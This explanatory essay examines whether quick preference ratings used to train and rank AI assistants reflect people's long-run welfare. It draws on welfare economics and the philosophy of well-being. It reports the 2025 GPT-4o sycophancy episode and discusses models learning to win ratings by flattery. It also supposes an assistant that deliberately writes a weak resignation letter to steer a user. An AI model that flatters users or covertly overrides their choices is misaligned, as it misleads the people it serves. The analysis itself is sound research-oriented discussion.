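# Do brief preference ratings track people's long-run welfare, and how could that be tested?

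## What is a brief preference rating, and what is it used for?

A brief preference rating is a person's judgement of an AI system's answer, made within seconds or minutes of reading it and before anyone has acted on it. Usually the person sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one, which is called a pairwise comparison. Companies that build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect these ratings in bulk to train the assistants, compare systems and decide which version to release. It is unclear whether the answer people prefer at first is also the one that leaves them better off a year later.

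Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to leave her job. She is bored, gets on badly with her manager, and has enough savings to last four months. She sees two answers side by side. Answer A is warm and confident, and advises her to resign now. Answer B is drier, and advises her to try one frank talk with her manager, then find another job before resigning. She reads both and clicks on A, all within half a minute. The click records which answer she preferred, but not whether she resigned or how the following year went.

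Here the woman who asked for advice is also the rater (the person who gives the rating), but very often the rater is someone else.

### Who gives the ratings, and how

Many raters are paid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment in which contractors watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and the average reply took three to five seconds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports applying the method to written answers from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. About 40 contractors read questions, many from OpenAI's customers, inferred what the customer had wanted, and ranked four to nine answers to each. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.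 To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor judge each comparison. Where they checked contractors against each other, the contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

The AI company Anthropic had raters talk with its model and choose between replies. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers discarded comparisons in which the rater was unsure. Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that these raters could mark how strongly they preferred one reply on an eight-point scale. For training, he says, the researchers reduced these marks to "chosen" or "rejected", which removed the difference between weak and strong preferences.

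Users also rate answers to their own questions, without pay. An assistant may show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each answer, or occasionally offer two answers and ask the user to choose. The best-known public collection of such ratings is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes, on conversations that averaged 1.3 turns. By 2026, Arena had collected tens of millions of votes, according to its *$100M in eight months*.

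A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer against whatever standard the rater has in mind, while a side-by-side choice compares two answers. The rater's standard changes over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) covers 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters did not know which models they were judging, and the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes cast by the same person, so a change in who was voting cannot be the whole explanation. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Comparisons therefore look steadier than thumbs ratings, which is one good reason to prefer them, though they could still measure the wrong thing.

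### What developers do with the ratings

The first use is training AI assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect raters' comparisons of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Given a question and an answer, the reward model outputs a single score. Developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly. They use the reward model in place of raters because training requires far more judgements than anyone could afford to buy from people.

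RLHF works very well when judged by brief ratings, the same kind of feedback it uses to train models. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3 itself.

Ratings are also used to rank AI models and inform decisions about releasing them. Arena publishes a leaderboard based on its users' votes, and AI developers test unfinished models there. Arena had counted more than 300 of these pre-release tests by May 2025. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

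The last step before a company releases a new version of a model is often an A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the company tracks how they respond. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use among the responses it tracks. In April 2025 these measures favoured an update to GPT-4o, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the user data and released the update. Within days it began to withdraw it because of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

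Human ratings are only one part of current training. OpenAI's account also mentions correctness, safety and conformity with its written specification of how models should behave. In mathematics, a program can check answers without relying on anyone's preferences. Developers also use AI models in place of people to make the comparisons, though Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest systems is unknown outside the companies. In a lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, he says preferences are used where there is no right answer to check against. Whether to leave a job is one such question.

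### From choices to scores

To turn a heap of choices into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer, or each system, gets a score r, and the difference between two scores fixes the chance that one beats the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, A's chance of winning is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so A should win about 1/1.37, or 73%, of the time. A gap of 2 raises this to 88%.

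Fitting the model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. If A's score is 1 higher than B's and the rater picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If she picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and fitting narrows the gap between the scores.

Leaderboards and reward models use the formula differently, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out. A leaderboard compares the same systems repeatedly, so one score per system is enough. A reward model has to score individual answers, including ones no rater has seen, so it must predict each score from the text.

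Arena scales its scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, the convention set out in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026). This makes small leads look large. In mid-October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1525 points to 1507 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (IT之家, *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). That 18-point lead corresponds to about 53 wins in every 100 comparisons.

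The score r is calculated only from raters' choices. Adding 1,000 to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so no point on the scale separates advice that helps from advice that harms. Two ruinous answers can differ by one point, as can two excellent ones. If raters always picked the longer answer, r would measure length and would still predict their choices very well. Nothing in the procedure refers to welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, so any link between r and welfare has to come from the raters' choices.

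Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, list unstated premises that RLHF inherits. One is that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for human values. Another is that people's shifting preferences do not make the reward model an unsuitable target. They put reward models' agreement with human raters' choices at roughly 60 to 75%.

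The calculation also leaves out whatever happens after the answer. In Ouyang and colleagues' set-up, the assistant receives a question, produces an answer and gets its reward, and the episode ends before any of the consequences that matter to the woman with the difficult manager.

### The chain from rating to welfare

For her click to indicate her welfare, a series of links has to hold, and each can break in its own way.

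- **Rating to belief.** She may prefer A for its kindness and still come away convinced by B's point about savings. Or she may like the prose and change her mind about nothing.
- **Belief to action.** People who believe that they should resign often don't. Her partner objects, or the month gets busy.
- **Action to consequence.** She resigns, and the result depends on facts that she could not check in half a minute, such as how many firms are hiring in her line of work. Luck comes in here as well: sound advice sometimes ends badly.
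- **Consequence to welfare.** She finds a better-paid job and misses her old colleagues. Whether her life now goes better depends on what makes a life go well, and people disagree about that.

A rating can be weakly correlated with welfare even when each link between them is fairly strong. If each of the four links had a correlation of 0.7, and each stage depended only on the one before, rating and welfare would correlate at 0.7 to the fourth power, or about 0.24. The assumption that each stage depends only on the one before could be too pessimistic. The woman knows things about herself that she never typed, and her choice of A may draw on them, which would tie the rating to her welfare more directly. A kind answer on a bad evening can also do some good, whatever she does next.

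Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful. They dropped the question because the contractors had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer, and asked instead about features of the text itself, such as sexual or violent content.

A rating can fail to reflect the welfare of the person who asked for two reasons: someone else may give it, and it may be given before the consequences are known. A contractor's quick comparison has both problems. The contractor has never met the woman whose advice is being judged, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors could misread what users wanted and could not see where an answer would end up. The woman's own click solves the first problem but not the second. A careers adviser who hears a year later how things went knows the outcome but is still judging on her behalf.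 A hindsight rating, which the woman herself gives once she knows some of the consequences, partly addresses both problems.

People often treat evidence about one gap as if it were evidence about the other. Chiang and colleagues found that Arena's voters agree well with expert raters. This is reassuring about who votes, but the experts also judged the answers before the results of using them were known. Lambert reports that developers have not settled whether someone other than the person who asked a question should judge the answers, because askers may favor answers that agree with them.

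### Three claims about ratings

"Ratings track welfare" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

The claim that matters to the woman at her keyboard is the one about single answers: when a person prefers answer A to answer B, A tends to turn out better for the person who asked.

The claim about ranking is that the system which wins more comparisons does its users more good. This can be true even when ratings are weak evidence about any single answer. Suppose one system gives better advice than another on every question, but raters prefer its answer only 55% of the time. One comparison is then barely more reliable than a coin toss, but over 10,000 independent comparisons the better system would win about 5,500, and chance would rarely move that figure by more than 100. This works only if raters' mistakes favour neither system. If the worse system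 is warmer, and raters like warmth enough to choose that system more often, collecting more votes will not correct the ranking.

The final claim, about training, is that ratings remain a reliable guide once developers have trained a system to earn them. Ratings might sort ordinary answers quite well but fail on answers from a system that has learned what raters like. The GPT-4o update gives some reason to worry about this. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and its early assessment was that this probably made the model more sycophantic. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the result. But the update included several other changes, so the ratings may not have been the main cause. OpenAI withdrew the model based on its own judgement of how it behaved, and published no measurements of how people fared after taking the model's advice.

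## When is a choice good evidence of what is good for the chooser?

To judge whether a policy makes people better off, economists usually look at what people choose. They call this method revealed preference. For example, they infer that a shopper who takes an apple when she could have had a pear prefers the apple. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, the theory starts from choice and treats a preference ordering as a formal summary of choices, whereas older theories gave preference some content, such as pleasure, and derived choices from it.

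Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that economists can interpret choice-based welfare analysis in two ways. On the first interpretation, a person has aims of her own and her choices are evidence of them. On the second, choice defines welfare, so a choice is not evidence of any separate aim. They adopt the second interpretation, partly because attempts to identify people's "true" aims tend to end in controversy. Bernheim grants elsewhere that equating welfare with well-being is intuitively appealing, but he thinks that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both face serious conceptual difficulties.

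If welfare is whatever people choose, it may look as though a brief preference rating can't be wrong. But the woman who asked whether to leave her job chose between two texts. Her click cost her nothing and committed her to nothing, and she could prefer answer A and still go to work the next morning. Anyone who defines her welfare by her choices should look at whether she resigned. So the click can only be evidence, and the argument that it is good evidence needs four premises:

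1. She knows what she is choosing between.
2. She cares about her own good.
3. She picks the answer that she thinks will serve it.
4. She would pick the same answer if someone asked her again in a slightly different setting.

### The premises and the job

A choice is better evidence of what is good for the chooser when she understands her options. The woman deciding whether to resign knows her boredom and her manager better than any adviser could, but she can't assess the job market in half a minute. Bernheim and Rangel list several ways in which people misjudge their options: they attend to only a few of them, forget relevant facts, forecast consequences badly, or learn too slowly from experience. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks only to the left before stepping into the road. That step is not evidence that the visitor wanted to be hit. If firms in the woman's line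 of work stopped hiring last month and she hasn't heard, her click on "resign now" is similarly poor evidence that resigning would be good for her.

How well a choice shows what is good for the chooser depends heavily on the request. Someone who asks for a limerick or a politer version of an email can see nearly everything that matters when they choose a response, but most of what matters about advice happens later, outside the conversation.

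Almost everyone cares about their own good, but people care about other things too. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made this point in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) explains that Sen distinguished three motives: self-interest, sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes his example of the last two. If hearing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture makes your own life better. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to act against it, your concern is commitment. Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

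Suppose the woman's team is short-staffed. If she would lie awake worrying about her colleagues after leaving, then staying is partly for her own sake. But she may click on B only because she thinks it wrong to leave them in their busiest month, even though she wouldn't lose sleep over it. Her choice then reflects what she believes she owes other people. It isn't a mistake, and a week's reflection might only make her surer. The same is true of a paid contractor who marks an answer down because the instructions say to.

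In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complained that economists give each person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, sum up what she thinks should be done and describe what she actually does. The same complaint applies to a reward model's score, which developers fit to what raters do and may be tempted to read as a measure of what is good for users.

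People also fail to choose what they think is best for them. The woman may see that B is the wiser answer but click on A because she enjoys being told to resign. The philosopher Daniel Hausman lists flaws that make a preference a poor guide to welfare, including overconfidence, inertia, inattention, short-sightedness and weakness of will. She has little reason to resist them when rating, since clicking on the answer she likes does her no harm. But rating also removes some temptations she would face in the real decision, so she might calmly click on B and then resign in anger on Monday.

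Consistency is the only premise that an outsider can check from choices alone, and people's choices are often inconsistent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug and then asked their price for selling it back valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups could go home with either a mug or the cash, so the wording made the difference. It seems irrational for the wording to matter so much, but the inconsistency doesn't show which price is the mistake.

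Passing the consistency check would not prove much either, because raters who always pick the longer answer are perfectly consistent. The formula that developers use to turn choices into scores also treats every reversal as chance. Suppose that people pick A over B in 73% of comparisons. The fitted scores would be the same whether people wavered at random or all picked A at night and B in the morning, with 73% of the ratings made at night.

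### One person, two evenings

In a 2009 journal article, Bernheim and Rangel proposed a way to keep choice as the guide to welfare even when people choose inconsistently. Economists still argue about it. They split every choice situation into a set of options, X, and an ancillary condition, d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the setting that may sway the chooser but that someone judging her welfare would treat as irrelevant. Their examples include when the person chooses, how the information is presented, and whether one of the options is labeled the "status quo".

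To tell an ancillary condition from a real feature of an option, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the choice for the person. If a planner has to give her a red car or a green one, he can sensibly ask which she would take, because the colour is the same to her whoever picks it. But her choosing late at night is no longer part of the option once the planner chooses for her, so the hour is ancillary.

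By this test, the warmth of answer A is part of the option if she is choosing between two texts to read, because she enjoys it whoever selected the text, but it is only presentation if she is choosing between resigning and staying. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw the line in different places, and think it useful to see exactly where they disagree. Here, the disagreement is over which options a rating is a choice between.

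Their rule says that x is unambiguously better than y, written x P* y, when the person never picks y while x is available:

x P* y if, in every situation (X, d) that counts and that offers both x and y, she does not choose y.

The rule is attractive partly because a series of improvements can never lead back to where it began. A second attraction is that if the chooser picks x from a set in any situation that counts, the rule never ranks anything else in that set above x. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this second property ranks more pairs of options.

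In the woman's case, the verdict depends on which evening's choice we count. On Tuesday evening she reads A and B and picks A within half a minute. On Wednesday evening she sees the same two answers and picks B, though she has learned nothing new in between.

| Choices that count | What she picked | Verdict of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday only | A | A is better |
| Wednesday only | B | B is better |
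| Both | A, then B | None |

Bernheim and Rangel think she can't settle it herself by saying on Thursday which of her two choices she stands by, because that would be just one more choice, made at one more moment. For Thursday's choice to decide, someone has to rule that it outranks the others. If she makes that ruling too, she needs a further choice to back it up, and so on without end.

When two choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel would use evidence other than the choices themselves to decide which one to discount. Suppose that a man picks x when he hears the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark for him to read, there is good reason to discount his choice of y. We could also test what the chooser knew, by asking the woman on Tuesday, just after her click, what B advised. If she can't say, she never took B in, and there is good reason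 to discount that click. Bernheim and Rangel would then call it a mistake, in the narrow sense that she misunderstood her options and chose differently when she understood them.

A later choice is not better evidence just because it is later. On Wednesday the woman may have skimmed both answers because she had seen them before. Even if she read them carefully, it is debatable which evening's choice better reflects her true preferences. Some economists trust choices made at a distance, when temptation is weak. Others reply that people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and over-intellectualise it from afar. A version of the second view fits the woman quite well, because on Tuesday she had just come home from the job and could feel how bored she was. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice cannot resolve this dispute.

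If she does learn something between the two evenings, her choices don't necessarily conflict. In their framework, the options depend on the information she has, so if she hears about a hiring freeze before choosing on Wednesday, she is choosing from a different set than on Tuesday. The same is true of a hindsight rating.

Most rating data contain no conflicting choices because raters judge each comparison only once. InstructGPT's developers, for example, usually collected a single judgement per comparison. Under the rule, A then counts as unambiguously better after being chosen once. This is very little evidence, and Bernheim and Rangel remark in another context that every choice is coherent taken by itself. They also show that where departures from consistent choice are small, their rule gives nearly the same results as ordinary revealed preference. Experiments are therefore needed to measure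 how much speed and display change what people prefer.

### What she would choose if she knew enough

A rival standard judges what is good for someone by the choice she would make with better information and more thought, rather than by her actual click. Its best-known defenders are Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge* (2008). Infante and colleagues report that Thaler and Sunstein count a decision as bad for someone if she would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The aim is still to make people better off "as judged by themselves", but the judgement that counts is the one they would make under those conditions. Hausman calls recovering such judgements preference purification.

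Hausman treats preferences as evidence of welfare, and as good evidence when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. He does not think welfare consists in getting what you prefer, even when the preference is well informed. For ratings, then, it is sensible to ask whether the rater's preference meets those conditions. The preference of a user choosing between two limericks is more likely to meet them than that of the woman with four months' savings.

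Infante and colleagues describe one method for purifying preferences, using the example of a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers aren't quite consistent. The doctor fits a psychological model to them with terms for known biases, such as the extra weight people give to losses, then sets those terms to their "unbiased" values and uses the model to infer what the patient would want. A developer could do much the same with ratings by estimating how much raters reward length and subtracting that effect.

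Liking a longer answer may not be a bias, because longer answers are sometimes more thorough. The statistics can show how much length sways people, but not whether it should. Infante and colleagues raise this kind of doubt about the whole approach, using a story about a cafeteria.

Joe chooses cream cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on the counter. To learn which he "really" prefers, we can imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings together with the intelligence of Einstein, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts and his own values determine a choice, he will choose the same way every time, wherever the cake is. If they don't, he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, just as Joe does, and Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he breaks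 by taking it. If we required a rational being to rank every option, he would have to invent a ranking where he had none, and that ranking would not be evidence of what Joe prefers.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfectly reasonable chooser trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no grounds for believing in one. Hausman replied that he does not need to assume such an agent. His example is a woman who cares about her health but goes on sugar binges and regrets every one. He argues that her own concerns show well enough what she would choose if she were fully rational. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), the three critics acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they attack, but they do not withdraw their criticism of it.

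The objection is strong against some corrections and weak against others. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when confusing tariffs lead it to pay more for the same electricity. Everyone agrees that paying less for the same thing is better. Now suppose the woman prefers answer A because it wrongly tells her that she can claim unemployment benefit straight after resigning. Correcting that preference needs no theory of her inner self. But if both answers have the facts right and she is torn between security and leaving her job, there may be no fact about which answer an ideally informed version of her would pick. A study that claimed to have found one would partly reflect its designers' opinion.

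### Informing a choice and overriding it

Even if a developer had good follow-up data showing that people in the woman's position mostly fared better after advice like B, it would not follow that the assistant should give her B when she wants A. Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, thinks economists should advise citizens rather than an imaginary benevolent planner who wants to know what would be best for everybody. If they did, and thought of officials as the citizens' agents, they might find that people want their choices respected even when they know those choices shift with the setting. His "opportunity criterion" therefore values people's freedom to choose among options, whether or not the preferences behind their choices are consistent. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes Sugden's larger aim as replacing utilitarianism as the moral basis of economics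 with contractarianism, which starts from what people could each agree to.

Much of this also applies to AI assistants. A woman who tells an assistant she has decided to resign and asks for help with the letter has made her wishes clear. If the assistant keeps bringing up her savings, or writes a weak letter so that she will reconsider, it treats her as a parent treats a two-year-old who asks for more chocolate. Infante and colleagues use that comparison to show that calling a choice a "mistake" makes the person correcting it look better than they should. The child really does want the chocolate, and the parent overrules that wish for the child's good, but is at least open about it.

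Thaler and Sunstein answer that nobody in the director's position can stay neutral, because the cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter. An assistant likewise has to lead with something, in some tone and at some length, and a developer who lets users' clicks decide these things has also made a choice. It seems right that developers can't avoid influencing people, but that doesn't show that they know which influence is best.

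A better reply is that informing a choice differs from overriding it. As Infante and colleagues report, Hausman and Welch contrast rational persuasion with "shaping", which means exploiting flaws in how people decide to steer them toward one option. Writing the letter and adding that a job search may outlast four months' savings is persuasion, because she can weigh the point and reject it. Infante and colleagues object that the contrast again assumes an inner rational agent, whose will the shaping bypasses. But we can draw a usable line without assuming that agent, by asking whether she can see the consideration and answer it.

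By that standard, training on clicks is a poor way to respect autonomy. If A won her click because it flattered her, her choice was shaped before anyone tried to correct it, and a system that learns from many such clicks will get better at shaping choices this way. The appeal to autonomy therefore counts against both systems that overrule people for their own good and systems that are good at winning their approval, but not against finding out how people fare. Hausman supports using purified preferences to measure welfare but has serious reservations about nudging anyone. A developer could publish what happened to people who took advice like A and let users draw their own conclusions.

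In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, want developers to go further and build longer-term effects into training. Their paper draws on existing findings and reports no new experiment. They use "alignment myopia" to mean training on immediate preferences with too little regard for later consequences. They argue that developers who train this way assume that whatever pleases users now will also benefit them and society later. They do not want to replace users' preferences with one fixed conception of long-term welfare, because standards of well-being are plural and differ between cultures, and they admit that the project raises questions of paternalism. They ask anyone who trains a system for the long run to state whose welfare it serves, over what period, by which values, and how its benefits and harms are distributed.

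Each of these changes the result for the job advice. Two weeks after resigning, the woman may be sleeping well for the first time in a year. At five months her savings are gone and she is borrowing from her sister. At three years she may be in work she likes and glad she left. A study that ended at two weeks would favour A, one that ended at five months would favour B, and one that ended at three years might favour A again. Her partner, who covered the rent, might rate the outcome differently at all three points. And if she values independence above comfort, she may not count the bad months as much of a loss.

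Using brief ratings to measure welfare means counting only the rater, over half a minute, by whatever values she had in mind when she clicked, though nobody chose these criteria for that purpose. The ratings also don't show how harms are spread across people. Suppose a thousand people take advice like A, nine hundred end up a little better off, and a hundred lose their homes. All thousand may have preferred A when they read it, and an average of their later welfare could still favour A, depending on how heavily the developer weighs the loss of a home against nine small gains.

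## How can a person's long-run welfare be measured?

Researchers need a later outcome, called the criterion, to check whether brief ratings track welfare. Choosing a criterion means taking a view on what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the usual views into three families. Hedonists think welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

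These criteria often agree. If the woman who asked about leaving her job resigns and ends up broke, miserable and wishing she had stayed, she has done badly by all of them. When they disagree, a study's result depends on which one its designers picked.

### Adding up moments

A hedonist would measure welfare by how people feel as they go about their lives. Researchers can prompt people at intervals to record how pleasant or unpleasant the present moment is. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out how to use such records. They distinguish two meanings of "utility". Decision utility, which economists infer from choices, is the weight an outcome carries when someone chooses. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility".

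They illustrate the difference with a man with profound amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten it, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility. The woman's click reveals decision utility at most, since she has not yet lived through a resignation.

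Kahneman and colleagues value a longer stretch of life by adding up the ratings of its moments. Suppose the woman rates each moment from −5 to +5, where 0 means neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The table gives invented monthly averages for the two courses she might take.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: resign now | +4 | +1 | −1 | −3 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
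| B: search first | −1 | −1 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +4 |

B comes out better over six months, but its running total overtakes A's only in the fifth.

Kahneman and colleagues prove that totals of this kind follow from three conditions: adding neutral time changes nothing, improving a moment never makes the whole worse, and replacing one stretch with a better one always improves the whole. Adding the raw numbers, as the table does, also assumes that the steps on her scale are equal, so that a month at +2 is worth two months at +1.

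The order of the months makes no difference to the total. Some philosophers object that a life that improves is better than one that gets worse, even if both contain the same amount of good. *Back to Kahneman* raises the practical difficulty that a stretch of life has its own total only if the reports capture everything relevant about how it felt and the stretch is independent of those around it. A resignation may not meet the second condition, because it can affect how she feels about every later job.

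The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life without your knowing they were unreal. Most people don't want to plug in. You might refuse because other people need you, so the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) suggests imagining that you are the last person alive. If plugging in still seems a mistake, welfare depends on more than how life feels.

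Flattery could produce a milder version of the machine. Suppose an assistant tells a man for years that his unpublishable novel is brilliant. He reports feeling happy whenever researchers ask, so the flattering assistant would score higher than an honest one in a study that measured only feelings.

Hedonists can reply that we dislike the machine because people who value real achievements usually end up happier, so the dislike is useful but doesn't refute hedonism. Kahneman and colleagues intend their method for cases in which someone has already judged experience to be the relevant criterion, and they don't claim that pleasure is all that matters. Kahneman later gave up on happiness, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*.

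### Questionnaires and objective results

Asking people about their lives as a whole is cheaper. In its guidelines on measuring subjective well-being, the OECD (2025) separates life evaluation, a considered judgement of one's life, from affect, which is how one feels at a particular time. It treats eudaimonia, the sense that one is living well and doing worthwhile things, as a further component.

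Life satisfaction is the most common measure of life evaluation. It fits best with a desire theory that gives priority to what people want for their lives as a whole. The orphan monk, a standard case in the philosophical literature, shows how it can mislead. He has lived in a monastery since childhood and may now leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what either life would be like, so he stays. He might well report being very satisfied with his life even if he would have been better off outside.

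The PERMA Profiler is broader and takes its name from the psychologist Martin Seligman's list: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. This is close to an objective list, but a questionnaire can only record whether people think they have these things. A man who has just joined a pyramid scheme may sincerely report purpose, accomplishment and new friends. Health questionnaires have a similar weakness. Almost any theory of welfare gives some weight to pain and tiredness, but someone training happily for a marathon will report more of both.

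These instruments are still useful. The OECD reports that answers about subjective well-being correlate strongly with later health and with results at work. People use answer scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 9, but it concludes that the data are still meaningful. That conclusion mostly concerns surveys of whole populations, and a scale that works well for those may be too coarse to detect the effect of one conversation with an assistant.

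Researchers can also measure income, health or skill directly, without relying on anyone's mood or memory. Objective-list theories give this approach the most support, although money is usually only a means to the things on the list. Critics often call these theories elitist because they count things as good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. If the woman took a better-paid job that she hated, a study that measured only her income would count the change as a success.

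### What people choose and what they expect to make them happy

People sometimes knowingly choose money over their own happiness. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave each of 2,699 people some of 13 hypothetical dilemmas. The respondents were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, Cornell students and a national telephone sample. One dilemma was between a job that pays $80,000 and leaves time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job that pays $140,000 and leaves time for about six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

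On average, people's choices matched their predictions of what would make them happier 83% of the time, and the mismatches were mostly in the same direction. Among the Denver patients, 12% expected to be happier in the job with more sleep but would take the better-paid one, while only 1% did the reverse. In all seven dilemmas that set money against something else, respondents favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

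The match was weakest where the decision was most like the woman's. When students chose between an apple and an orange, the answers matched 95% of the time. When they chose between following their interests and a more practical career, the figure fell to 62%, and 35% expected the interesting path to make them happier but would take the practical one. (These percentages leave out students who expected no difference.)

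Only 7% of the students said that any such mismatch in their own answers was a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret it. Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect 11 other aspects of life. Sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status all helped explain the choices, but the student's own happiness mattered far more than any of them. A one-point rise in expected happiness went with a rise of 0.46 points on the six-point choice scale, compared with 0.12 for sense of purpose.

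Asking the same people which option they would choose and which would make them happier may have exaggerated the mismatch between the answers. The average gap between the share who would choose an option and the share who expected it to make them happier was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 points when different people answered each.

A happiness criterion will therefore sometimes count a rating as wrong when the rater knowingly preferred something else. If the Cornell students are representative, this could happen in about a third of comparisons of career advice. But Benjamin and colleagues asked only about hypothetical choices and expected happiness, so their 83% figure doesn't measure how often people's choices actually make them happier. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue that people make systematic errors in forecasting their own experience,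 underestimating how much they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerating the importance of whatever they are attending to at the time.

### Asking again later

It seems natural to ask the woman after a year whether she is glad she took the advice. Desire theorists who count only informed desires have the most reason to trust her answer, because she now knows things she couldn't have known when she clicked. But even a fully informed desire may not show what is best for a person. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. She would sincerely endorse that life, yet it is hard to believe that it is the best one for her, though some philosophers accept that it is. The woman also isn't fully informed, because she will never find out how staying in her job would have gone.

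Memory is also selective. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

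Their explanation is that people remember an episode by roughly averaging its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Among colonoscopy patients, the correlation between the length of the procedure and how bad they later judged it to be was only 0.03. If the woman's memory followed the same rule, she would score A at 3.5, the average of its peak (+4) and its end (+3), and B at 2, so she would remember A as better even though B's total is twice as high. These experiments covered short episodes that were either pleasant or unpleasant throughout, so the rule may not hold for six months with both pleasant and unpleasant parts.

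She may also defend her choice, because after resigning and telling everyone that it was the right thing to do, she has a motive to keep believing it. This bias raises her opinion of bad advice more than of good advice, because good advice needs less defending.

Outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out when luck played a large part in the result, can push her judgement the other way. Suppose that advice like B works out for 80 people in 100, and advice like A for 60. If people judge the advice purely by its results, 20 of the 100 who took B will fault it, although it was the better advice, and 60 of the 100 who took A will praise it. If we picked one person at random from each group, there would be a 12% chance that A had worked out and B had not.

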